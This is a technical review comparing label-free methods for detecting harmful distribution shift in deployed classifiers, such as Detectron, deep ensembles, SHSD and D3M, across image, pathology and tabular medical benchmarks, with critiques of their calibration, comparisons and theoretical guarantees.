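The ensemble's entropy test flagged 82% of 50-image batches from Camelyon17, while its disagreement test flagged only 13%. Ginsberg and colleagues do not explain the gap. The error rate of f rose from 7% to 19%. If the share of split votes had risen by the same amount, the binomial test on disagreement would have flagged about 76% of the batches. The members must therefore have voted the same way on many of the images they got wrong. Their probabilities still changed, which the entropy test can detect.

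Detectron's disagreement version also counts contradictory labels, and it flagged 97% of Camelyon17 batches of only 10 images. Ginsberg and colleagues included ensembles to show what training for disagreement adds, and the strongest evidence comes from Camelyon17. There are evidently networks that stay accurate on the source hospitals but label the new hospital's images differently, and training on the batch finds them when ordinary training rarely does.

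The benefit was smaller on CIFAR-10.1. With 10 images, training for disagreement raised the detection rate from 23% to 37% for the disagreement statistic but only from 33% to 35% for entropy. With 50 images, the gains were 9 points for the disagreement statistic and 24 points for entropy.

The ensemble's disagreement results on the heart data are too erratic to support a conclusion about ensembles on tabular data. The test flagged 2% of batches with 10 patients, none with 20 and 32% with 50. A test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would have only a 0.6% chance of producing no alarms in 100 unshifted batches. Frequent split votes on source patients do not explain the lack of alarms at 20. If the ten networks split their votes on more than 83% of source patients, even 20 split votes out of 20 would not trigger an alarm, but then no batch of 10 could trigger one either, and two did.

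### How fair the comparison is

Detectron and the CTST used boosted trees on the heart data, while the other detectors used a small neural network. The two models performed similarly on source patients but very differently on target patients. Detectron's entropy version flags 88% of batches of 20 patients and the ensemble's entropy flags 32%, but this difference reflects both the detector and the model. An ensemble of boosted trees would have separated the two effects. The comparison between Detectron and the CTST does not have this problem, and it shows a clear advantage for Detectron's entropy version at 10 and 20 patients.

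The image ensembles also differ from the standard method, in which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues give every member its own random starting weights. Ginsberg and colleagues started each CIFAR-10 network from a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet and gave only its last layer new random weights, so the members shared nearly all their starting weights. The Camelyon17 networks started similarly but trained for five passes through the data instead of 200, so they had less time to diverge. This may have contributed to the 13%, and ensembles with fully random starts might do better.

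As described earlier, the Camelyon17 calibration batches mix hospitals, which may also inflate Detectron's results. Images from one hospital share staining and contrast, so a CDC might be able to change its labels for all of them with one rule. Testing batches from a single source hospital would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such test.

The published standard errors, at most 5 percentage points, cover only the random choice of the 100 batches. They leave out three other sources of variation:

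- The batches overlap heavily. There are 323 target heart patients, so 100 batches of 50 use each patient about 15 times. Other hospitals might give quite different results.
- All 100 target batches share one alarm threshold. With 100 calibration runs, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% could easily be 3% or 8% in reality. If the statistic follows bell curves of equal width, a test with 50% power at a false-alarm rate of 5% has 41% power at 3% and 59% at 8%.
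- On the heart data, the small calibration pool may raise Detectron's false-alarm rate to about 8% for batches of 20 and 15% for batches of 50, by the rough estimate given earlier. That would also inflate its power.

None of these effects is likely to explain a 55-point lead on Camelyon17. They matter more for the smaller differences, such as the one between Detectron and ensembles on CIFAR-10.1.

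Detectron's advantage may come partly from the source data's class labels, which the CTST, MMD and H-divergence do not use.

With 50 images from Camelyon17, black-box shift detection and Mahalanobis distance flagged 87% and 89% of batches using only the network already in use. Detectron improved detection by 11 points but required hundreds of training runs. Its advantage is much larger with 10 images, so it is more useful to a hospital that can't wait for 50.

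### An earlier benchmark with simulated shifts

In 2019, Rabanser and colleagues compared a domain classifier with other detectors in a larger benchmark with artificial shifts. They altered sets of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by adding noise, rotating or moving the images, removing a class, or making small changes designed to fool an image classifier. The table gives the percentage of shifts detected at the 5% level, averaged over all the simulated shifts.

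| Detector | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 19 | 28 | 47 | 47 | 70 | 79 |
| MMD on features from an untrained network | 20 | 27 | 40 | 43 | 61 | not run |
| Domain classifier | 1 | 3 | 11 | 21 | 51 | 67 |

The domain classifier was the weakest of the three at every sample size up to 1,000, and was still weaker than black-box shift detection at 10,000. This agrees with the CTST's poor results on CIFAR-10.1. Both studies used the same basic procedure, a ResNet-18 trained on half the data, so they may share its weaknesses. *Conformal C2ST* found that a test that counts correct answers has less power than a test on ranks, and neither benchmark includes a test on ranks.

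Black-box shift detection flagged 12% of batches of 50 on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 47% on the simulated shifts. The 47% is an average that includes severe distortions, which any detector should flag. Results on artificial shifts may therefore overstate how well a detector works on the milder differences between two natural collections.

The same benchmark shows that supposedly unshifted data can contain a shift. Rabanser and colleagues compared the standard MNIST training and test images, expecting no alarm, and found a significant difference. Their domain classifier picked out many images of the digit 6, which leaned slightly to the right in the training images and were more open in the test images. The difference was harmless, but a benchmark that treated the split as unshifted would have counted this correct detection as a false alarm.

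*Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a study of changing data in online retail, reports reproducing the detection rates of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov and MMD tests in the 2019 benchmark. It describes those Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests as run on raw inputs and their random projections, not on a classifier's output probabilities. The replication therefore does not cover the table's figures for black-box shift detection or the domain classifier.

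### Independent tests and newer benchmarks

A literature search found no independent study that runs deep ensembles, a CTST and Detectron on the same shifts. Ginsberg's thesis covers the same three benchmarks and repeats the 83% result on CIFAR-10.1, so it adds no independent evidence. The D3M paper reruns these benchmarks for a new detector from the same research group. Marchant and colleagues ran Detectron on heart-disease data to compare its training loss with their own. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) favours Detectron for samples of fewer than 100 inputs because it needs little tuning and performs best at that size. This is evidence that other researchers find the method useful, but it doesn't test the ranking.

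Detectron is not the only method that lacks a common test. Stolte, Kappenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity*, reviewed 118 ways to compare two datasets, including MMD, H-divergence and classifier-based tests. They rated the methods on 22 criteria, such as what kinds of data each can handle, but did not run them against one another. They knew of no previous comparison that covered many of the approaches.

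Research on tabular shifts often addresses other questions. *TabFSBench* (2025), for example, measures how well models perform when a table's features change, rather than how well detectors identify the change. Mougan Navarro (2025) does study detection in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, using a modified CTST. His method calculates how much each feature contributed to f's prediction for each input, then trains a domain classifier on those contributions instead of the raw inputs. A feature that f ignores contributes nothing, so a change in that feature alone should not cause an alarm. He reports that this method is more sensitive to changes in a model's behaviour than tests on the input distribution are.

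*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a larger comparison. It tests detectors on 14 shifts, including the three that Ginsberg and colleagues used. Seven of the datasets are ordinary tables, and the other seven are images or texts that a pretrained network has converted into rows of numbers. The deployed models are TabPFN and TabICL, which take the labelled training rows as input alongside the new rows and classify the new rows without further training.

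The benchmark includes 15 existing detectors, but not Detectron, a CTST or a deep ensemble. Four of the 15 are versions of methods in the Detectron paper, so the two studies' results for these methods can be set side by side. The table gives the percentage of batches flagged, with 50 inputs per batch in the older study and 128 in the newer one.

| Detector | CIFAR-10.1 (50 / 128) | Camelyon17 (50 / 128) | Heart disease (50 / 128) |
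|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box shift detection | 12 / 89 | 87 / 94 | 46 / 81 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 4 / 67 | 89 / 40 | 66 / 47 |
| MMD | 5 / 68 | 69 / 100 | 27 / 100 |
| H-divergence | 4 / 50 | 23 / 100 | 37 / 100 |

MMD and H-divergence improved greatly. This fits the explanation Ginsberg and colleagues gave for the two methods' poor results, which was that their developers had tested them only on samples of 200 or more. The team had also consulted the developers of H-divergence and tried training its generative models on source data first, but the method still detected little in small batches.

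Batch size cannot be the whole explanation, because Mahalanobis distance did worse on Camelyon17 and the heart data despite the larger batches. The newer study also used different models and features, and the choice of features can evidently matter as much as batch size.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues propose a relative of Detectron called CALD. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to disagree with its original predictions on the target batch while staying accurate on a small labelled set of source inputs. Detectron counts disagreements, but CALD measures the loss on the labelled source inputs after retraining. The two goals should conflict less if the batch is shifted, so CALD flags a shift when this loss is unusually low.

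With TabPFN, CALD flagged 100% of CIFAR-10.1 batches, 19% of Camelyon17 batches and 71% of heart-disease batches. With TabICL, it flagged 99%, 100% and 71%, respectively. The researchers suspect that the Camelyon17 results differ because the part of TabICL that CALD retrains is about ten times larger. Changing the model but not the detector moved the Camelyon17 rate by 81 points, so differences in the older heart-disease results, where both changed together, may be partly due to the model.

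On the heart data, both versions of CALD detected fewer shifts than MMD and H-divergence. Training a model to disagree therefore does not guarantee an advantage on tabular data, at least for batches of more than a hundred patients. CALD's figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset using data from the known shift. They report that a fixed learning rate gives similar results on average.

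## Telling harmful shifts from harmless ones

The main comparison included no harmless shifts, which change the inputs but leave f working as well as before. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees, then tested it at many other angles. Its accuracy was nearly the same at every angle from −5 to 85 degrees. A batch of digits rotated by 10 degrees does not come from P, so a CTST with enough images could learn to recognise the new angle and correctly raise an alarm, but retraining the model in response would waste effort.

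Unnecessary alarms can also harm people. Ginsberg and colleagues point out that if Detectron approves a model for two new hospitals but not for a third, patients at the third may receive worse care. In one of their tests, Detectron quickly raised an alarm when a model trained on photographs of light-skinned celebrities was given photographs of other celebrities.

### Harm defined as disagreement

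Ginsberg and colleagues define harm without target labels, by comparing models with one another. A covariate shift is harmful, relative to a class of models F and a loss limit ε, if F contains two or more models g₁, g₂, … that all do well on P but are more likely to disagree on an input from Q:

$$\ell(g_i, P) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \Pr_{x\sim Q}\bigl(\text{some } g_i(x)\ne g_j(x)\bigr) > \Pr_{x\sim P}\bigl(\text{some } g_i(x)\ne g_j(x)\bigr)$$

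The first inequality in the paper's formula is reversed. As printed, it would require the models to perform badly on P, but the accompanying text makes the intended meaning clear.

This definition measures only the possibility of error. If two models disagree on 30% of target inputs, their error rates there add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more, but the errors may all be the other model's rather than f's. The definition also sets no minimum size for the increase, so a rise in disagreement from 10.0% to 10.1% counts as harmful.

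Disagreement can still be a useful sign of error. When Ginsberg and colleagues added CDCs to a Detectron ensemble on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, accuracy rose on the images that all the models still agreed on. This suggests that the images on which CDCs disagreed with f early on tended to be ones f had misclassified.

### False alarms and missed failures

Suppose a laboratory value lies between 10 and 50 for every source patient, and patients above 40 are at high risk. The model f has learned this cut-off and makes no mistakes on P. All target patients have values below 5.

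If low values are safe, f is right about every target patient. But a model that predicts high risk above 40 or below 5 is also perfect on P, and it disagrees with f on every patient in the batch. Detectron can train such a model and raise a false alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* illustrates the same problem with a perfect classifier whose inputs move to a new region.

Now suppose that low values are dangerous, so f is wrong about every target patient, and that every model in F predicts high risk only above a single cut-off. The good models all have a cut-off near 40, so they predict low risk for the target patients. A CDC could disagree with f on these patients only by moving its cut-off below 5, which would misclassify most source patients. Detectron therefore finds no disagreement and misses f's complete failure on the target patients. Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledge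 that Detectron can miss harmful shifts because of the class of models from which f was learned.

In principle, this second problem does not arise if the model class contains the true labelling rule. Nguyen and colleagues prove this by taking the true rule as the second model. It disagrees with f exactly where f is wrong, so if f's error is higher on Q than on P, the disagreement is higher on Q too.

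Making the class more flexible brings more false alarms, however. For two classes, Nguyen and colleagues let ξ be the largest increase in disagreement with f, from P to Q, that any good model can produce. They show that

$$\xi = \mathrm{TV}(P,Q) - 2\eta$$

A model that disagrees with f on some inputs can be used as a domain classifier by labeling those inputs "target" and the rest "source". The quantity η is the gap between the error of the best such classifier and the lowest possible error. If the model class is very flexible, η can be close to zero, so nearly every shift counts as harmful and the definition is almost equivalent to checking whether P equals Q. If the class is simple, η can be so large that ξ falls to zero.

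### Tracking estimated errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* proposes a detector, SHSD, that estimates f's errors instead of looking for disagreement. It builds on Podkopaev and Ramdas's method for tracking a deployed model's errors, which needs labels. SHSD replaces the true errors with the predictions of a second model:

1. Use half of the labelled held-out source data to train an error estimator, a model that predicts how large f's error will be on an input.
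2. Use the other half to choose two thresholds. One defines a large true error, and the other defines a large estimated error. At most 20% of the inputs flagged by the estimator may have a small true error, and within that limit the thresholds should catch as many large errors as possible.
3. In deployment, track the share of inputs that the estimator flags, and raise an alarm when it has clearly risen.

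The bound used in the third step holds at all times simultaneously, so checking it after every input does not raise the false-alarm rate.

The estimator does not have to be accurate about the size of an error, only to put most large errors above most small ones. Let S be the event that it flags an input and L the event that f's error is large. Then

$$\Pr_Q(L) \ge \Pr_Q(S \text{ and } L) = \Pr_Q(S) - \Pr_Q(S \text{ and not } L) \ge \Pr_Q(S) - \Pr_P(S \text{ and not } L)$$

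Suppose that f makes large errors on 15% of source inputs. The estimator flags 12% of source inputs, 10% correctly and 2% wrongly. If it flags 20% of deployment inputs, and still wrongly flags at most 2%, then f must make large errors on at least 18% of them, so it has become worse.

The last inequality in the formula assumes that wrongly flagged inputs are no more common in deployment than on source data. If the extra flagged inputs in the example were all wrongly flagged, f would be no worse than before and the alarm would be wrong. Across the study's shifts, the assumption held only about half the time, but when it failed, the rate of wrongly flagged inputs was often less than one percentage point higher in deployment than on source data. These shifts mostly involved groups that were rare or absent in the training data, or data from other US states and years. They do not show what happens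 when the estimator has to extrapolate, as it would for laboratory values below 5.

The main experiments use a version of SHSD that compares the share of correctly flagged large errors with the same share on source data. This version is more powerful than one that compares against all large source errors, but its guarantee covers only errors that the estimator catches. If the estimator becomes better at catching errors after a shift, the share of correctly flagged errors can rise even when f's total error does not.

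On simulated shifts in four tabular datasets, SHSD detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A shift counted as harmful if the same test would have raised an alarm using the true errors. Tracking the average estimated error instead detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. SHSD achieved its results even though its error estimators explained only 10% to 26% of the variance in the errors. On census data, where models trained on one state predicted incomes in others, SHSD detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false.

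### SHSD against Detectron

The study also ran Detectron and SHSD on 1,700 simulated streams of health-survey data (NHANES I). The first 1,300 inputs in each stream contained no shift. The table gives the percentage of harmful shifts detected and the percentage of alarms that were false, by the number of inputs tested.

| Inputs | Detectron, detected | Detectron, false | SHSD, detected | SHSD, false |
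|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 96 | 61 | 40 | 2 |
| 3,000 | 98 | 60 | 63 | 2 |
| 3,500 | 98 | 60 | 67 | 2 |
| 8,593 | 98 | 60 | 74 | 4 |

Something was wrong with Detectron's calibration, so this result is not strong evidence that it cannot tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. On unshifted batches of 100, it raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 tests, or 66%, and on unshifted batches of 1,000 it raised 1,493. A working threshold at the 5% level would produce about 85. The paper does not state the significance level or explain the excess. One possible cause is that Detectron was calibrated on f's training records.

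The paper's count of shifts suggests that about 60% of those generated from this dataset were harmless by its criterion. A detector that flagged every batch would therefore catch every harmful shift, and about 60% of its alarms would be false. Detectron's results were almost exactly the same. The comparison doesn't show how a correctly calibrated Detectron would respond to harmless shifts. The evidence for SHSD is more informative because SHSD raised no alarms before the shift. But to be this cautious, it needs hundreds or thousands of inputs, whereas Detectron was designed for 10 to 50.

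### How D3M samples disagreement

D3M, which is related to Detectron but draws random predictions instead of training CDCs, is also designed to ignore harmless shifts. Nguyen and colleagues build it in three stages.

**Train.** The developer gives f a Bayesian last layer. For each input, an ordinary network outputs one logit per class, but this layer outputs a mean and a variance per class, which describe a normal distribution q(z | x) over the logits z. Training maximises

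$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\bigl[\log \mathrm{softmax}(z)_y\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl[q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr]$$

where softmax converts logits into probabilities and p(z) is a standard normal distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions, while the second discourages the layer from becoming too certain about its logits. The model's final prediction averages the probabilities over many draws of z.

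To calibrate, D3M draws a batch of held-out source inputs with replacement and labels the whole batch 5,000 times. Each time, it draws a set of logits for every input, divides them by a temperature τ, and picks a random label from the resulting probabilities. It records the share of labels that differ from f's and keeps the largest of the 5,000 shares. It repeats this for 1,000 source batches.

At deployment, D3M repeats the calculation on the target batch and raises an alarm if the result is at or above the (1 − α) quantile of the 1,000 source values.

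After deployment, the hospital stores only f and the threshold, and runs each batch through the model without further training. The hospital cannot add D3M to an arbitrary classifier, because f needs the special last layer. But the developer can train that layer on top of a frozen network, as Nguyen and colleagues did for Camelyon17.

The random labels are necessary because draws from the last layer mostly agree with f, but the labels also change what the test measures. D3M draws the logits separately for each input, so a draw, unlike a CDC, is not a coherent alternative model. Nguyen and colleagues do not discuss it, but their description implies that when τ = 1, the probability that a random label differs from f's prediction is exactly one minus f's probability for the class it predicts. The test result therefore depends on the target batch only through f's confidence in each prediction.

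Suppose f has 90% confidence in each of 10 predictions. A draw contradicts one of them on average, but the highest number of contradictions in any of 5,000 draws is usually five or six. If confidence falls to 80%, that maximum usually rises to seven or eight. D3M can detect this change, but it will miss a shift that leaves f confident but wrong. Nguyen and colleagues used τ = 1 on the CIFAR-10, heart-disease and hospital data, and τ = 2 on Camelyon17.

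### D3M's detection rates

The table gives D3M's detection rates in per cent at the 10% significance level, with the standard deviation across ten training runs.

| Dataset | n = 10 | n = 20 | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40 ± 10 | 45 ± 10 | 74 ± 12 | 91 ± 11 | 99 ± 1 |
| Camelyon17 | 89 ± 20 | 93 ± 5 | 99 ± 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Heart disease | 38 ± 19 | 25 ± 28 | 69 ± 33 | 93 ± 10 | 99 ± 1 |

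The standard deviations show how much the detection rate depends on the training run. With 50 heart patients, some runs must have detected far fewer than 69% of the batches. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that D3M's results on small batches are noisier than those of other detectors.

Every baseline number they print beside these figures matches the one in Ginsberg and colleagues' paper, so they seem to have copied the results rather than rerun the tests. Ginsberg and colleagues used a 5% significance level, which gives D3M, tested at 10%, an advantage. On 10 heart patients, for example, D3M's 38% looks much better than the 24% of Detectron's disagreement version. If Detectron's statistic follows bell curves of equal width, 24% at the 5% level corresponds to about 37% at the 10% level. On 10 CIFAR-10.1 images, the same conversion raises Detectron's 37% to about 51%, compared with D3M's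 40%. The comparison also omits Detectron's entropy version, which was stronger overall.

D3M's reported figures are optimistic for two reasons. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly for high detection rates on these known shifts, but a hospital can't tune on shifts that haven't happened yet. They also repeated the training until they had ten runs with false-alarm rates below 10% on fresh source data, and left out the other runs. A hospital can check false-alarm rates in the same way before deployment, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend.

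### Hospital patients over time and by age

Harmless shifts are a more direct test of D3M's purpose. Nguyen and colleagues used records from more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with 900 features per patient, including laboratory results from the first 48 hours after admission. The model predicted whether a patient would die within 14 days, and D3M tested batches of 200 patients at the 5% significance level.

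To study a shift over time, they trained f on patients admitted before 2018 and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. Its performance barely fell. They report that D3M kept a low false-alarm rate, while the other detectors tended to raise more unnecessary alarms. A monitor of harmful shifts should behave this way. The result is also consistent with D3M being a test of confidence, because a change in the records that doesn't affect f's confidence cannot trigger it.

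To create a harmful shift, they trained the model f on patients aged 18 to 52, of whom 0.8% died, and replaced from 0% to 100% of the test patients with people aged 85 or older, of whom 7.8% died. The model's performance fell clearly as the share of older patients grew, and D3M and the other detectors all detected the shift.

The shifts in the two experiments differ in size as well as harm, so a detector that ignored small shifts and flagged large ones would give the same pattern of results without measuring harm. A stronger test would include a large harmless shift and a small harmful one.

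### What D3M's guarantees assume

Nguyen and colleagues prove that D3M limits false alarms under harmless shifts and detects harmful ones, but only for an idealised version. This version searches all models with low source error for the one that disagrees most with f on the batch, as Detectron tries to do. The proofs cover two-class problems with independent inputs and no concept shift, but not the random labels that the real D3M uses.

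For a shift on which no good model disagrees with f more than it does on P, the false-alarm rate is at most

$$\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,O\!\left(e^{-N\varepsilon_0^2 + d}\right)$$

N is the number of labelled training examples, and ε₀ is a safety margin between the error allowed in training and the error allowed on P. The VC dimension d is the largest number of inputs that models in the class can label in every possible way, which is a measure of the class's flexibility. With 50,000 training examples and a margin of one percentage point, Nε₀² is 5. Ignoring constants, the bound is then useful only if d is below about 5, but the VC dimension of a neural network is usually far larger.

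The guarantee also uses the disagreement definition of harm, so it does not cover every shift that leaves f's accuracy unchanged. In the laboratory example, the model with two cut-offs disagrees with f more on Q, so the shift counts as harmful even if f classifies every patient correctly.

Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap with a lemma that equates more disagreement with more error. It assumes that the total variation distance between P and Q is at most κ, that model error is bounded by ε, and that disagreement with f rises by at least 2(κ + ε). But the probability of any event, including disagreement, can change by at most the total variation distance. If κ is 0.3, disagreement can rise by at most 30 percentage points, while the lemma requires at least 60. The lemma's condition can be met only if κ and ε are both zero, meaning there is no shift.

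The guarantee of detection also requires the maximum disagreement that good models can reach to be higher on Q than on P. Suppose one good model disagrees with f on 12% of source inputs and 5% of target inputs, and another disagrees on 2% of source inputs and 10% of target inputs. The second model makes the shift harmful by definition, but the maximum falls from 12% on P to 10% on Q, so the test has little power. Nguyen and colleagues show that this cannot happen if ξ is more than twice f's source error. With a source error of 7%, disagreement would have to rise by more than 14 percentage points.

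### Why every method needs an assumption

The laboratory example also shows why no method can determine from unlabelled target data alone whether a shift is harmful. Two populations could have the same source patients, source labels and target inputs, but differ in whether values below 5 are safe, so that f makes no mistakes on Q in the first population and is wrong every time in the second. Both are cases of covariate shift, because the relation of inputs to labels doesn't change within either population. Every method receives identical data from the two populations, so it must give the same result for both, and that result is wrong for one of them.

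An assumption about the true labels can rule out one of the populations. Nguyen and colleagues describe a group of methods that bound f's target error by its source error plus the largest increase in disagreement that any model in a chosen class can produce. The bound holds if the class contains the true labelling rule. If the class contains only models with a single cut-off at 40, the bound is 0%. Allowing a second cut-off raises it to 100% on the same data.

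Other methods estimate error from a model's confidence or its sensitivity to small changes in the inputs. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* points out that these methods depend on correlations that do not always hold.

The problem is easier when the source data contain every kind of target input and the relation of inputs to labels has not changed. The target error is then a reweighted source error:

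$$\Pr_Q\bigl(f(x)\ne y\bigr) = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\}\right]$$

The weights are the same density ratios as in WATCH. Suppose f is wrong for 20% of patients aged 65 or older and 10% of younger ones. If the share of older patients grows from 30% to 60%, and patients within each age group stay the same, the overall error rises from 13% to 16%. This estimate requires no target labels, but it does require labelled source data and a good estimate of q(x)/p(x). It can't be made for patients with values below 5, because p(x) is zero there.

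For those patients, a few labels are more useful than a better detector. If f is right about all 20 patients in a random sample of target patients, an error rate above 14% can be rejected at the 5% level, whatever the model class.
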